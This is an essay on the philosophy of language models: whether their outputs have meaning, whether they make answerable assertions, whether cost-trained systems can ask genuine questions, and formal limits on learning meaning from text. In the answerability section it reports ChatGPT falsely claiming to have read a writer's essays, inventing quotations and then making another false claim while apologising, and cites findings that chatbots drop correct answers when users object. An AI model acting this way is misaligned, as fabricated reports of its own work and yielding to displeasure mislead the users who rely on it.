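When Mara says "Not that one" about a box, what she means depends on which box she has in mind. In 1957 the philosopher H. P. Grice built a general theory on observations of this kind. He argued that speakers mean something when they intend to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention, and he hoped to explain the meaning of words and sentences in the same way. If he was right, a word's history in a community isn't enough to give it meaning, because somebody also has to mean something by it.

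Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, develop this idea into an argument for claim 2, that a model's sentences mean nothing apart from the meaning readers give them. Their premises are that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

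### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so the sentence can make either of two claims. Suppose Sita says it because she has mistaken a piece of sports equipment in the window for an animal. Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners understandably take her to be talking about the equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what the sentence meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available.

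They add two variations. If Sita can't tell which kind of bat it is, it would be odd for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", because the sentence seems to require a choice she hasn't made. And if she overhears the sentence and reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her report means whatever the first speaker intended, even if she doesn't know what that was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can borrow a meaning without knowing it, but they trace the borrowed meaning back to an intention. Their objection therefore differs from Bender and Koller's, which was that a text-only system has had no contact with bats.

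Many sentences without ambiguous words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take "she" to be Maya. But if Sita has poor eyesight, "she" may be Sita, and the glasses would explain how she could see so far. "Malik is quite tall" needs a comparison class, because a boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the speaker's intention settles such cases, and that if a model produced these sentences without intentions, there would be no fact about what was said.

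This still leaves sentences that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context. To cover them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and that infinitely many possible languages could assign meanings to them. A community's conventions determine one assignment, but a speaker has to be using those conventions. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines whether she is speaking Canadian English, in which the sentence is about footwear, or British English, in which it may be about a car. But she can't mean the car when she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to recognize that intention.

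The argument is least convincing when it extends from "bat" to every word. "Bat" has two possible meanings in English, and something has to select one, but Sita never has to choose English over a possible language in which "window" means Tuesday. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognise the risk of crediting speakers with too much thought, and answer that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has two concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment. If the animal concept leads her to say "bat", then she implicitly intends the animal, whether or not she could explain this. That answer is sensible, but it makes intentions much easier to have. An implicit intention now looks like an internal state that distinguishes the two senses and helps to produce the word, and experiments can partly settle whether language models have such states.

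### Whether models have the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack a speaker's intentions. Tokens need not match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whether it names the animal or the club. The same network design can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the design marks the numbers as language. Training rewards only correct predictions, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast a model with a speaker, Sita, when someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She recalls that the F train goes to West 4th Street, near the university, and chooses words to express that. A model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may give incompatible answers to the same question on different occasions.

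The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network, before attention adjusts it to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training moves the vector for "racket" in one direction when the word occurs near "tennis" and "serve", because this improves the prediction of sports words, and in another when it occurs near "din" and "banging". They cite experiments which found that language models encode fine-grained word senses. The argument from the training objective is another case of the redescription fallacy. Random choice among tokens doesn't rule out an internal state that favours some answers over others.

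The newsletter writer anotherpanacea argues more generally, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, that listing a language model's parts can't establish that it lacks intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the parts accurately and find no intentions among them, but a similar description of neurons would not mention intentions either, and people have them. This doesn't show that models have intentions.

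Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably fail Grice's own requirement, which is harder for a model to meet than the implicit version. They describe post-training as optimizing a score for how well a text continues the dialogue, and such a score need not consistently favour text that conveys any particular proposition. The score also reflects the average preferences of paid raters, not what the current user believes or will come to believe. These are reasons to doubt that a model intends to inform anyone of anything, but weaker reasons to doubt that it distinguishes one kind of bat from the other.

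### How meaningless sentences could inform

Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why people learn so much from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt Putnam's thought experiment about an ant. In their version, the ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader, Sita, can read it as English only by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning and think chatbot output has only this kind.

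Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their account, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. But the reader knows the question, and the answer is relevant only if "bat" names an animal. If "bat" meant sports equipment, the answer would be obviously false. A reader who wants to learn something therefore has good reason to read "bat" as the animal.

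This explains how a reader picks an interpretation, but not why the sentence is so often true under that interpretation. The ant's trail gives Sita no reason to check her window. A chatbot's answer about bats is worth believing because training has made its output depend, however indirectly, on what people wrote about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could compare the answer to tree rings, which show a tree's age although nobody meant anything by them. But people can read tree rings without knowing a language, while the chatbot's answer informs only readers who apply the conventions of English. It would be strange if those conventions reliably led readers to the truth and yet did not apply to the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that if a chatbot asserts nothing, its answers are not testimony, and philosophers still need another account of how people get knowledge from them.

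### Inheriting a reference without intending to

Several replies start from causal theories of reference and have to address Kripke's condition that speakers intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark fails this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, asks whether the condition requires a matching intention or only the absence of a conflicting one, such as the aardvark owner's. If language models have no mental states, as he assumes, they could never satisfy the first version but would automatically satisfy the second.

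For a name in a language model's output to refer, something has to connect the model with earlier uses of that name. Koch says the training mechanism does this by preserving the reference of the words in the training text. He applies this causal account to proper names and to what he calls paradigm terms. He is concerned only with what the words refer to, not with what a model might mean by them. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do in speaking. Koch has since defended the causal account against Green's criticism.

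Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the name "Muhammad" to object to such accounts. Millions of people have the name, but a model has one code for it. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of that code, these accounts imply that the name would refer to him even when a chatbot tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This is a serious problem for any theory that connects a whole string of letters with one dominant cause, but less serious if the model's state when it produces the name also depends on the conversation, in which the customer has just introduced himself.

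Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still be true or false because of its designers' intentions. This account fits a bank's form letter well, since somebody decided what "you" and "your balance" would stand for. Stone and Stojnić point out that it fits chatbots less well. In a 2025 conversation published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg, she asked ChatGPT to help her select essays for a literary agent. The chatbot referred to her essays as "those pieces", but no designer had planned that reference.

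In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp rejects the assumption that all meaning has to come from an intention. She distinguishes two accounts of how words get meaning. On the subjectivist account, it comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, and on the consumerist account, it comes from the language the producer uses. She thinks human speech has meaning in both ways and a model's output only in the second. If so, a model's words can inherit their reference without the model intending them to, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have identified a difference between models and people without showing that a model's output lacks meaning.

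Emma Borg replies that deference to a community gives content to sentence types, the repeatable sentences of a language as opposed to particular utterances of them. On her view, a model that prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain" therefore prints a sentence that already has content. This answers the claim that every word needs an intention on every occasion, but it doesn't settle which meaning "bat" has in the original example, because the sentence type "A bat is stuck in the window" is ambiguous too.

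### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that intentions don't fix what words mean even when people use them. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The sentence is false and the contestant loses the point. Nobody concludes that "rats" meant cats, or that the sentence meant nothing. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests the patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

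Their explanation comes from psychology. To speak, a person first forms a message and then selects words from a mental dictionary, in which related entries compete. Usually the person selects the right entry, but someone who means to say "cat" sometimes says "rat". Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected entry determines which word the person has produced, and the conventions of the language determine what it means. A language model also selects words, though by a different mechanism, and it learned them from text in which they already had their meanings, so no further intention is needed for them to have meaning when the model uses them.

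This account gives the same verdict on Sita as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do. The animal word led her to speak, so she said something false. Her intention matched the word she selected, so her case doesn't help us choose between the two theories. In the slip about rats, the contestant's intention differed from the word selected, and that case favours Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still answer that the contestant is a competent speaker with many other intentions, and that a slip has meaning only against such a background. But if the background can lie outside the particular utterance, it is fair to ask why the people who wrote the training text can't provide it.

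Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić. Here too they want grammatical rules, rather than the speaker's intentions, to determine what a word refers to. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear a mistake, as if "her" had to refer to Reagan, although the speaker obviously means Thatcher. But other sentences allow two readings. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may be retaliating against Phil or joining in against Stanley. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has two possible structures, each of which determines who "him" is. This still leaves the question of which structure the speaker produced. For a language model, one would have to find out whether anything inside it determines which structure it produced.

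Their other argument is that people can't criticize a chatbot's sentences unless those sentences have meaning. When Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word", and it quoted lines that she had never written. The claim was false, and a sentence can be false only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that it was false under its ersatz meaning, which would be enough for a complaint. But that is a roundabout way of saying that the claim was false, and it isn't clear what it adds.

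### The library and the new name

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the term bibliotechnism for the view that a model's sentences inherit their meaning from human writing. A library has no intentions, but its books have meaning because the people who wrote them did. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is also meaningful, although the copier understands nothing. Most of what a model produces is not a copy, so they begin with very simple models based on short runs of words and work up to modern ones. They argue that even a new sentence can derive its meaning from old ones, provided the system is causally sensitive to whether its output is intelligible under the conventions of the language.

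Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves meaning only because it preserves the text. They also doubt that a model is sensitive to intelligibility. If a community used the same sentences as English with wildly different meanings, and produced the same texts, training would produce the same weights. That is true, but it shows only that the weights alone don't fix the meaning. Putnam's Twin Earth example showed the same about brains, and people on both planets still mean something by "water." The imagined community is also peculiar, because people who used "rain" for what English speakers call sunshine would not write that rain makes the streets wet unless the meanings of many other words had changed to match.

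Names that a model invents pose a more serious problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and describe the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody in the training text used it for him.

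One answer is that the description supplies the reference. All its words come from human writing, and Kripke allowed people to introduce a name for whoever fits a description. Koch also thinks a model could introduce names this way. But introducing a name seems to be an act, which a library doesn't perform. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that rescuing bibliotechnism would complicate it so much that there would be little reason left to hold it.

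They consider a simpler explanation, that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. This is more plausible under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions when its overall behaviour shows the right patterns. On this view, a system can have an intention without being conscious or having a particular component that stores it. For anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, the new names are evidence that models have intentions. Someone who rejects the theory can accept that attributing intentions to the model predicts its output well and still deny that it has any.

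Stone and Stojnić accept that the new name refers but deny that reference requires an intention. They imagine a friend who produces the Starlight description while trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, and misremembering the facts. In their view, the text is still about Robespierre. This intuition is less convincing than the one about the quiz. If the friend has chosen the name for Barras, one could equally say that the text is about Barras and describes him incorrectly, much as a false belief about Gödel is still about Gödel. In their second, better example, a friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", having intended the names the other way round. Anyone who heard this would call the rooster Ted.

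### Use, rules and commitments

If intentions don't give words their meaning, perhaps use does. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab. Describing how the two use these calls explains what the calls mean, without mentioning any accompanying thought. A model trained on a transcript could learn that "slab" tends to follow "pillar" without ever taking part in any building. But a model that controls other software and deletes a file when a user asks is doing something much closer to the assistant's job.

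Wittgenstein also asks what makes a use correct. In his example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and the rule of adding two up to 1,000 and four after that. Having a formula in mind wouldn't help the pupil, because he could misapply it too. Wittgenstein answers that following a rule belongs to a custom, in which people train and correct one another and mostly agree about what counts as going on correctly.

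The example is awkward for both sides. Training on what people wrote makes 1,004 improbable, but being improbable is not the same as being wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't simply appeal to what is in Sita's head either, because if a mental formula doesn't determine how to apply it correctly, neither does a mental intention by itself.

Robert Brandom developed the idea of correctness into a theory of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argues that to assert something is to make a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. If Tom says that the key is in the red box, he is also committed to its not being in the blue one. If Mara asks how he knows, he must give a reason or withdraw the claim. Speakers keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things responds reliably, but in Brandom's view it makes no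 claim, because it can't tell that whatever is red is coloured and not green.

Unlike that parrot, a current chatbot can say what follows from its statements, give reasons and withdraw a claim that someone has refuted. The best argument for counting it as answerable is that Brandom's theory requires no special inner state beyond this. People create the norms by treating one another as committed, and they already treat chatbots that way when they demand sources or point out contradictions. Parents also hold small children to their words before the children fully understand commitment, and this is partly how the children become speakers. If a system keeps the score accurately and changes its claims for good reasons, a critic who denies that it is answerable has to say what else is required.

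The strongest opposing argument is that a system can reproduce the moves of a practice without bearing their consequences. When Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT's claim to have read her essays, it apologized, promised a full and honest response, and said it could usually read posts on one website but not on another. Stone and Stojnić report that it hadn't read the posts on either site. It made the right moves for withdrawing a claim while making another false one. They also cite research from 2024 in which chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Someone who is answerable for a claim is supposed to give it up for a reason, not because the listener is displeased. People often fail at this too, but they can lose trust, friends or a job as a result. When a chatbot gives bad advice, someone else usually bears the consequences. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia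 held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The evidence from these conversations favors the critics' argument about commitments, though systems that remember earlier conversations and revise their claims more reliably would weaken it. But this doesn't show that the sentences are meaningless. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. They say that a chatbot can conform to the conventions of a language without taking part in them. In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, Krämer (2025) makes the related observation that people can do written arithmetic correctly by manipulating digits without thinking about what the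 digits mean. Their sums can still be wrong, because other people use the digits as numbers. Similarly, the passenger could rely on the chatbot's sentence about fares, and the tribunal could find it false, without deciding whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

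## Whether a cost function can capture language used to find questions

People often start talking before they know what to ask, unlike the passenger who consulted Air Canada's chatbot. For example, a woman tells her doctor that she has been tired lately, and while describing her week she realizes she wants to know whether her new tablets are to blame. According to claim 4, a system trained on a cost function loses this use of language, in which people talk to find out what their question is.

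The critic argues that a cost compares a model's output with some standard, such as the token that came next or the answer that raters preferred, and that this standard has to exist before the cost can be calculated. The woman at the doctor's had no such standard, because if she could have said in advance what the right question would be, she would already have had the question. The critic concludes that no cost could have guided her to it, and that a system that has learned only by lowering costs has not learned to do what she did.

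### Searching for something unknown

The puzzle appears in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, where Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it. Socrates turns this into the dilemma that people can't search for what they know, because they already know it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

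Socrates replies with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy, who has never studied geometry, how to make a square with twice the area. The boy says the sides should be twice as long, then sees that this gives sixteen square feet when he needs eight. He tries three feet and gets nine. He then admits he doesn't know, and Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off, because now he would be glad to search. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area.

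Plato explains the boy's success as the recollection of something his soul already knew. A more ordinary explanation is that the boy could check an answer before he could produce one, because he could count square feet. This explanation weakens the argument against cost functions, since a cost function also lets a system search for something nobody has given it, provided there is a way to check. But it was Socrates, not the boy, who came up with the question and thought of the diagonal.

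R. G. Collingwood, an English philosopher and archaeologist, gave a more everyday example in *An Autobiography* (1939). His car won't go, so he takes out a spark plug, tests it, and observes that number one plug is all right. This answers the question "Is number one plug the reason the car won't go?", which is narrower than "Why won't the car go?" and which he had to think of first. Collingwood concluded that nobody can tell what a statement means without knowing which question it answers, and he complained that the philosophers around him discussed statements in isolation.

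The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer took up Collingwood's idea in *Truth and Method* (1960), the main modern work of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. He thought asking questions was harder than answering them. For him, a genuine question requires someone who wants to know and recognizes that they do not, and its answer must still be open. A teacher who questions a class already knows the answer, so Gadamer calls this a question without a questioner. The openness is also limited, because every question rests on assumptions. If one of them is false, the question is wrongly put and no answer can settle it.

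Gadamer also denied that any method can teach people to ask questions. In his account, people's opinions keep them from asking questions, and a question occurs to them when something fails to match their expectations and they can no longer maintain their opinion.

His French contemporary Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about speech in general. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he argued that speaking completes a thought rather than translating a finished one into words, so speakers partly learn what they think by saying it. He distinguished speech that forms a new meaning from speech that reuses meanings already in circulation. This distinction matters to the critic of language models because a model learns from texts whose writers have already done the work of forming new meanings.

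These descriptions of what inquiry is like for people do not rule out a training procedure that leads to it. Gadamer's remark about method is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. He meant that nobody can write down rules that yield good questions when followed, but gradient descent doesn't give a model such rules. It adjusts the model's weights using examples, which is perhaps closer to how students learn to ask good questions by spending years around people who ask them.

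### Gadamer and the chatbot

Wang (2021) used philosophical hermeneutics to ask whether AI is capable of understanding. Much of the later work is also about understanding and covers questions less. Razeghi (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reports Pinell's argument that language models have not acquired natural language in Gadamer's sense because they lack four things: groundedness in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. The ability to ask is not on the list, but a follower of Gadamer could infer from the last two items that language models lack it, on the grounds that questions arise when inherited opinions break down and the models have inherited none.

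*Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (2025) draws on Gadamer to argue that understanding another person requires that one's own prejudices can be called into question, and that AI cannot achieve this. By "prejudices" Gadamer meant the judgements people bring to a situation and need in order to make sense of it. The paper counts taking a patient's history among the tasks at risk. A doctor who has decided that a tired patient is overworked might abandon that view when she mentions that she takes tablets, and then ask a different question.

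A column in Communications of the ACM describes how people uncover their assumptions by asking one another why they said or did something. The column doubts that a model could infer these assumptions from text, since people can't write down what they are unaware of. That reason is not enough, because texts also contain information their writers never stated. Krämer gives the example of a model that can work out the distance from Palermo to Berlin from many texts about Europe, even if none of them mentions it. But someone still has to want to know the distance before the model works it out. The column leaves open whether statistical inference could reach something that nobody has considered.

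Krämer and other philosophers published a collection on language models in the journal *Philosophy & Digitality*. As Durt and Krämer explain in their *Introduction*, most of the contributors hold that models produce sensible text without understanding it, and want to know how this is possible. Krämer describes a division of labour in which people pose the questions and interpret the answers while the machine calculates with tokens. She thinks this difference makes the technology useful, so she can accept much of claim 4 without regarding it as a complaint. But her division describes one way of using the machine, in which a user types first and waits. A system that spends hours repairing a program has to decide for itself what to check next, as Collingwood did with his car.

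Gadamer held that no one fully controls a genuine conversation or knows in advance what will come out of it. In *talking to & from smart machines*, McCarty (2024) asked a mailing list of humanities scholars what it would take for a language model to have such a conversation. He had been reading a long exchange between a computer scientist and a model, and the model struck him as an eager student or a very able ping-pong opponent. A single transcript from 2024 is weak evidence about current systems. The eagerness he noticed may also come from what developers chose to reward in post-training, so a different reward might reduce it.

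### How to score a question

Linguists and statisticians have shown that, for a large class of questions, a number can measure how good a question is before its answer is available. The critic's argument implies that this is impossible.

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer, and in 1973 he treated a question as the set of its possible answers. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof refined this in 1984 with a theory in which a question divides all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping groups, and a complete answer picks out one group. "Which of Mara and Tom moved the key?" divides the possibilities into four: neither of them, only Mara, only Tom, or both. Someone can understand this division without knowing which group contains the truth, which is one way to resolve Meno's dilemma.

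Once a question is a division of possibilities, one can calculate how much its answer should reduce uncertainty. Suppose a detective has eight suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty, and considers them equally likely. Her uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If H stands for uncertainty in bits and P(a) for the probability of answer a, then

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(a) H(after answer a).

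Four of the eight suspects are left-handed. If the detective asks whether the culprit is left-handed, either answer leaves four suspects and log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, so she gains 1 bit. Suppose she asks instead whether the butler did it. The answer is yes with probability 1/8, and then no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, seven suspects remain, with log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so she gains only about 0.54 bits on average. Three questions that each halve the number of suspects always find the culprit, while asking about one suspect at a time takes almost 4.4 questions on average.

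The question that would give the detective the most bits is not always the best one to ask. If the butler is about to board a ship, it may be wiser to ask about him first, although the answer will probably tell her less. A more elaborate score can account for this by counting what she could do with each answer. A model trained with either score as its reward could learn to ask better questions in situations it had never encountered. So the critic is wrong if claim 4 means that no cost function can apply to asking questions.

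### The ninth suspect

Now suppose the detective notices nine used cups in the kitchen. There were eight guests, so somebody else may have been in the house.

This might be the most important moment in the investigation, but expected information gain gives it no value. The formula compares questions by how they divide a given set of possibilities. Here the set contained eight people, so no question about them could have had the ninth person as its answer. If the detective adds the stranger to her list and considers all nine equally likely, her uncertainty rises from 3 bits to log₂ 9, about 3.17, so by this measure she knows less than before she looked in the kitchen.

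An obvious repair is to reserve some probability for "someone else" from the beginning. If that probability is 1/9, asking whether the culprit is one of the eight has an expected gain of about 0.5 bits, so the question is now worth asking by the formula. But the detective can estimate how likely the butler's shoes are to match a footprint only because she has seen his shoes, and she can't do the same for someone she knows nothing about. Once she has ruled out the eight, she can't use the formula to work out what to look for, but she can use the cup.

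She could go further and start with a list of everyone in the country. The stranger would then be on it, and the ninth cup would be ordinary evidence that makes some people on the list more likely to be the culprit. This works until she begins to suspect that the death was an accident. If it was, "Who did it?" was wrongly put, in Gadamer's sense, and even the complete list of people did not contain the right answer. She can add accidents to the calculation, but only after she notices that they are missing.

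The difficulty applies to this formula and not directly to the cost function used in next-token prediction. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to suspects, and standard models give every token in their vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so a model could always write a question about the ninth cup. A critic can fairly answer that random typing could also produce that question. An adequate account must explain how a system would come to ask it when the cup matters and the person who set the task has mentioned only eight guests.

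### Whether a fixed objective rules out inquiry

Defenders can point to training text that includes detective stories, forum posts about cars that won't start, and Plato's dialogues. Keeping track of what a good investigator doesn't know yet would help a model predict what the investigator will say next.

The critic can reply that writing tends to preserve the questions that led somewhere, often tidied up afterwards to look as if the writer had them all along. Gadamer reports a similar point that Collingwood made about history. Collingwood thought that historians can recover Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar from the course of the battle because it succeeded, but can't recover his opponent's plan because it failed. The abandoned questions may be the ones a learner needs to see. This reply has some force for textbooks and published papers, but less for forums, where people often rephrase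 their question several times before anyone can help.

The critic's other answer is that the cost function can favor the worse question. If the detective in a training text ignores the ninth cup and asks about the butler, a model that gives a high probability to a question about the cup has a higher cost than one that expects the duller question. That is true, but detectives in many other stories do ask about the odd cup, and a model can learn from those to expect the question in a new story. Prediction still cannot mark the better question as better in a case where nobody asked it.

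Another reply is that a fixed objective does not determine what a system will say in a new conversation, and that thinking otherwise is the redescription fallacy. A program that checks proofs applies a fixed standard, yet it can reward a proof nobody has seen before. The critic's argument relied on the phrase "a target fixed beforehand", which can mean either a particular output or a test that many outputs could pass. Only next-token prediction needs a particular output as its target.

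The critic can restate the argument so that it applies to tests. A proof checker works because mathematicians have already agreed on what counts as a proof. People have no comparable agreement about what counts as a good question, and a good question sometimes changes their view of what they should be looking for. The detective was supposed to name the culprit among the guests, so by that standard the cup was a distraction. The question could easily be rewarded after the stranger confessed, but training requires rewards on many cases before the system is given a new one.

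Users also contribute to what a conversation produces. *Techno-Contexts and the Birth of Novelty* (2025) answers the complaint that an AI assistant brought nothing new to a philosophical discussion by arguing that talking with such systems creates new contexts in which people describe the world and themselves differently. Gadamer's work supports this reply. He held that an old text can put a question to its reader, and he criticized Collingwood for refusing to separate the question an author had in mind from the one the text actually answers. If readers can find questions in a text that its author never thought of, users can find them in a chatbot's output too. Razeghi similarly treats outputs as proposals for people to contest, and suggests designing systems that offer counter-questions.

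In these cases, though, the reader ends up asking the question. Gunkel (2025), in *Does Writing have a Future?*, would object to requiring a speaker behind the words, which he traces to a Western habit of treating speech and the author's intention as the source of meaning. His objection works better for statements than for questions, because a statement can be true or false whoever produced it, while a genuine question in Gadamer's sense needs someone who lacks the answer and wants it.

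The strongest reply to the critic's argument is that people ask questions even though questions appear in neither evolution's objective nor the one that predictive coding attributes to the brain. A fixed objective therefore does not make inquiry impossible. Gadamer's own account begins with a failed expectation, which is roughly what a prediction cost measures.

The critic has to say how a person's response to a failed expectation differs from a model's. When a base model predicts badly in training, the procedure only adjusts its weights. When a detective who has told everyone that the butler did it sees the ninth cup, she has to give up her theory or explain the cup away. A genuine question puts the asker's beliefs at risk. A chatbot that asks "Which city are you flying from?" lacks the answer, and the answer is open, but no reply could put a belief at risk.

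This is a real difference between the detective and the booking assistant, but it is harder to turn into a difference between people and models. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so nothing a user says changes what the model learned in training. That doesn't settle the matter, because people with severe amnesia retain almost nothing new and can still wonder about something and change their minds within a conversation. A model can also withdraw a hypothesis and reason differently for the rest of an exchange. Whether a belief was then at stake depends on whether the model has internal states that work like beliefs, and whether it gives them up for good reasons or merely because the user objected. The critic's argument therefore doesn't prove that cost functions exclude inquiry, but a practical problem remains because nobody knows how to score a new question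 before seeing where it leads.

### What would count as evidence

Choosing among given questions is the easiest ability to test. A tester can describe the eight suspects, let a system ask about them, and compare the expected gain of each question with that of the best available question. The scoring is automatic, and the tester can invent new suspects to rule out memorized answers. A system that does well can use questions efficiently, but because the tester supplied the possibilities, the result has no bearing on the example of the ninth cup.

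Reframing a problem is harder. The tester states a problem that rests on a false assumption, such as that one of the guests is guilty, and includes a clue that the assumption is false without drawing attention to it. To pass, a system has to challenge the assumption and then investigate something different. The test also needs cases in which the assumption is sound, since otherwise a system could get full marks by challenging everything. It should also allow for reframings that the tester did not expect. Similarly, *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) argues that interpretations of cultural works naturally conflict and that evaluators should not always try to remove the ambiguity.

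Even a well-made test of reframing has a limit, because whoever planted the clue had already thought of the better question. Gadamer distinguished questions from problems, which are what remains of questions once they are detached from the situation that prompted them. Test items are problems in this sense, so a system's skill at them does not show whether it would have found the question in a situation nobody had prepared.

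The most demanding evidence would be a question that a system posed unprompted and that people then took up because they came to think it worth answering. No tester would have known the question in advance. Uptake is an imperfect measure, since people neglect good questions and pursue fashionable ones, and it is weak evidence that the system wanted to know the answer. Establishing who asked the question would also require the full record of prompts, a search for earlier versions of the question, and a count of the failed suggestions. If a researcher asks a model for a thousand questions and publishes the one that turns out well, much of the credit may belong to the researcher for picking it.

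## Mathematical limits on learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. Since 2021, researchers have tried to replace such thought experiments with proofs. A proof needs an exact definition of meaning and an exact description of what the text contains, and whether meaning can be learned depends on both. One theorem takes the meaning of an expression to be its value, such as 8 for 2+6. Another deals with what follows from a sentence, and the most recent one with what a speaker intended to convey.

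### Assertions in program code

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that has read all the Java code on GitHub but never seen any of it run. They held that it could never learn what the programs do. An obvious reply is that code often contains tests, in which a programmer asserts that two expressions have the same value. If a program sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3, the learner gets a clue about what setting a variable does.

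In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could acquire from clues in text. They gave the learner an oracle that correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real text would provide. The learner can be any computer program, however slow, as long as it eventually stops. It turns each expression into a representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner has emulated the meaning of the language if the second program is always right.

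The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues call strong transparency. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals 2+6, and stops at the first yes. When it repeats the search for 3+5, it stops at the same string, so that string's position in the list can represent the value. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with.

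Variables and pronouns are not transparent, since "it" refers to different things in different places. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues show that the learner can then fail, using a family of tiny programs that each check whether some number n is less than M and print the result. The text gives n but never the value of M, which is the same in all the programs and may be infinite. If M is infinite, the check is always true, and the oracle confirms this for every n the learner tries. The learner has to stop somewhere, say at one million. It would have received the same answers if M had been 1,000,001, so it produces the same representation in both cases. But for an n of two million, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001, so the second program must get one of them wrong.

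This proof is correct, but it has little bearing on the difference between text and the world. The learner fails because it doesn't know the value of M. Being able to run the programs wouldn't help, since running them for any finite number of values gives the same information as the oracle. The failure also depends on requiring a correct answer for every n. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find out all it needs about M by repeatedly halving the range. If it could consult the oracle again when it met two million, one question would be enough.

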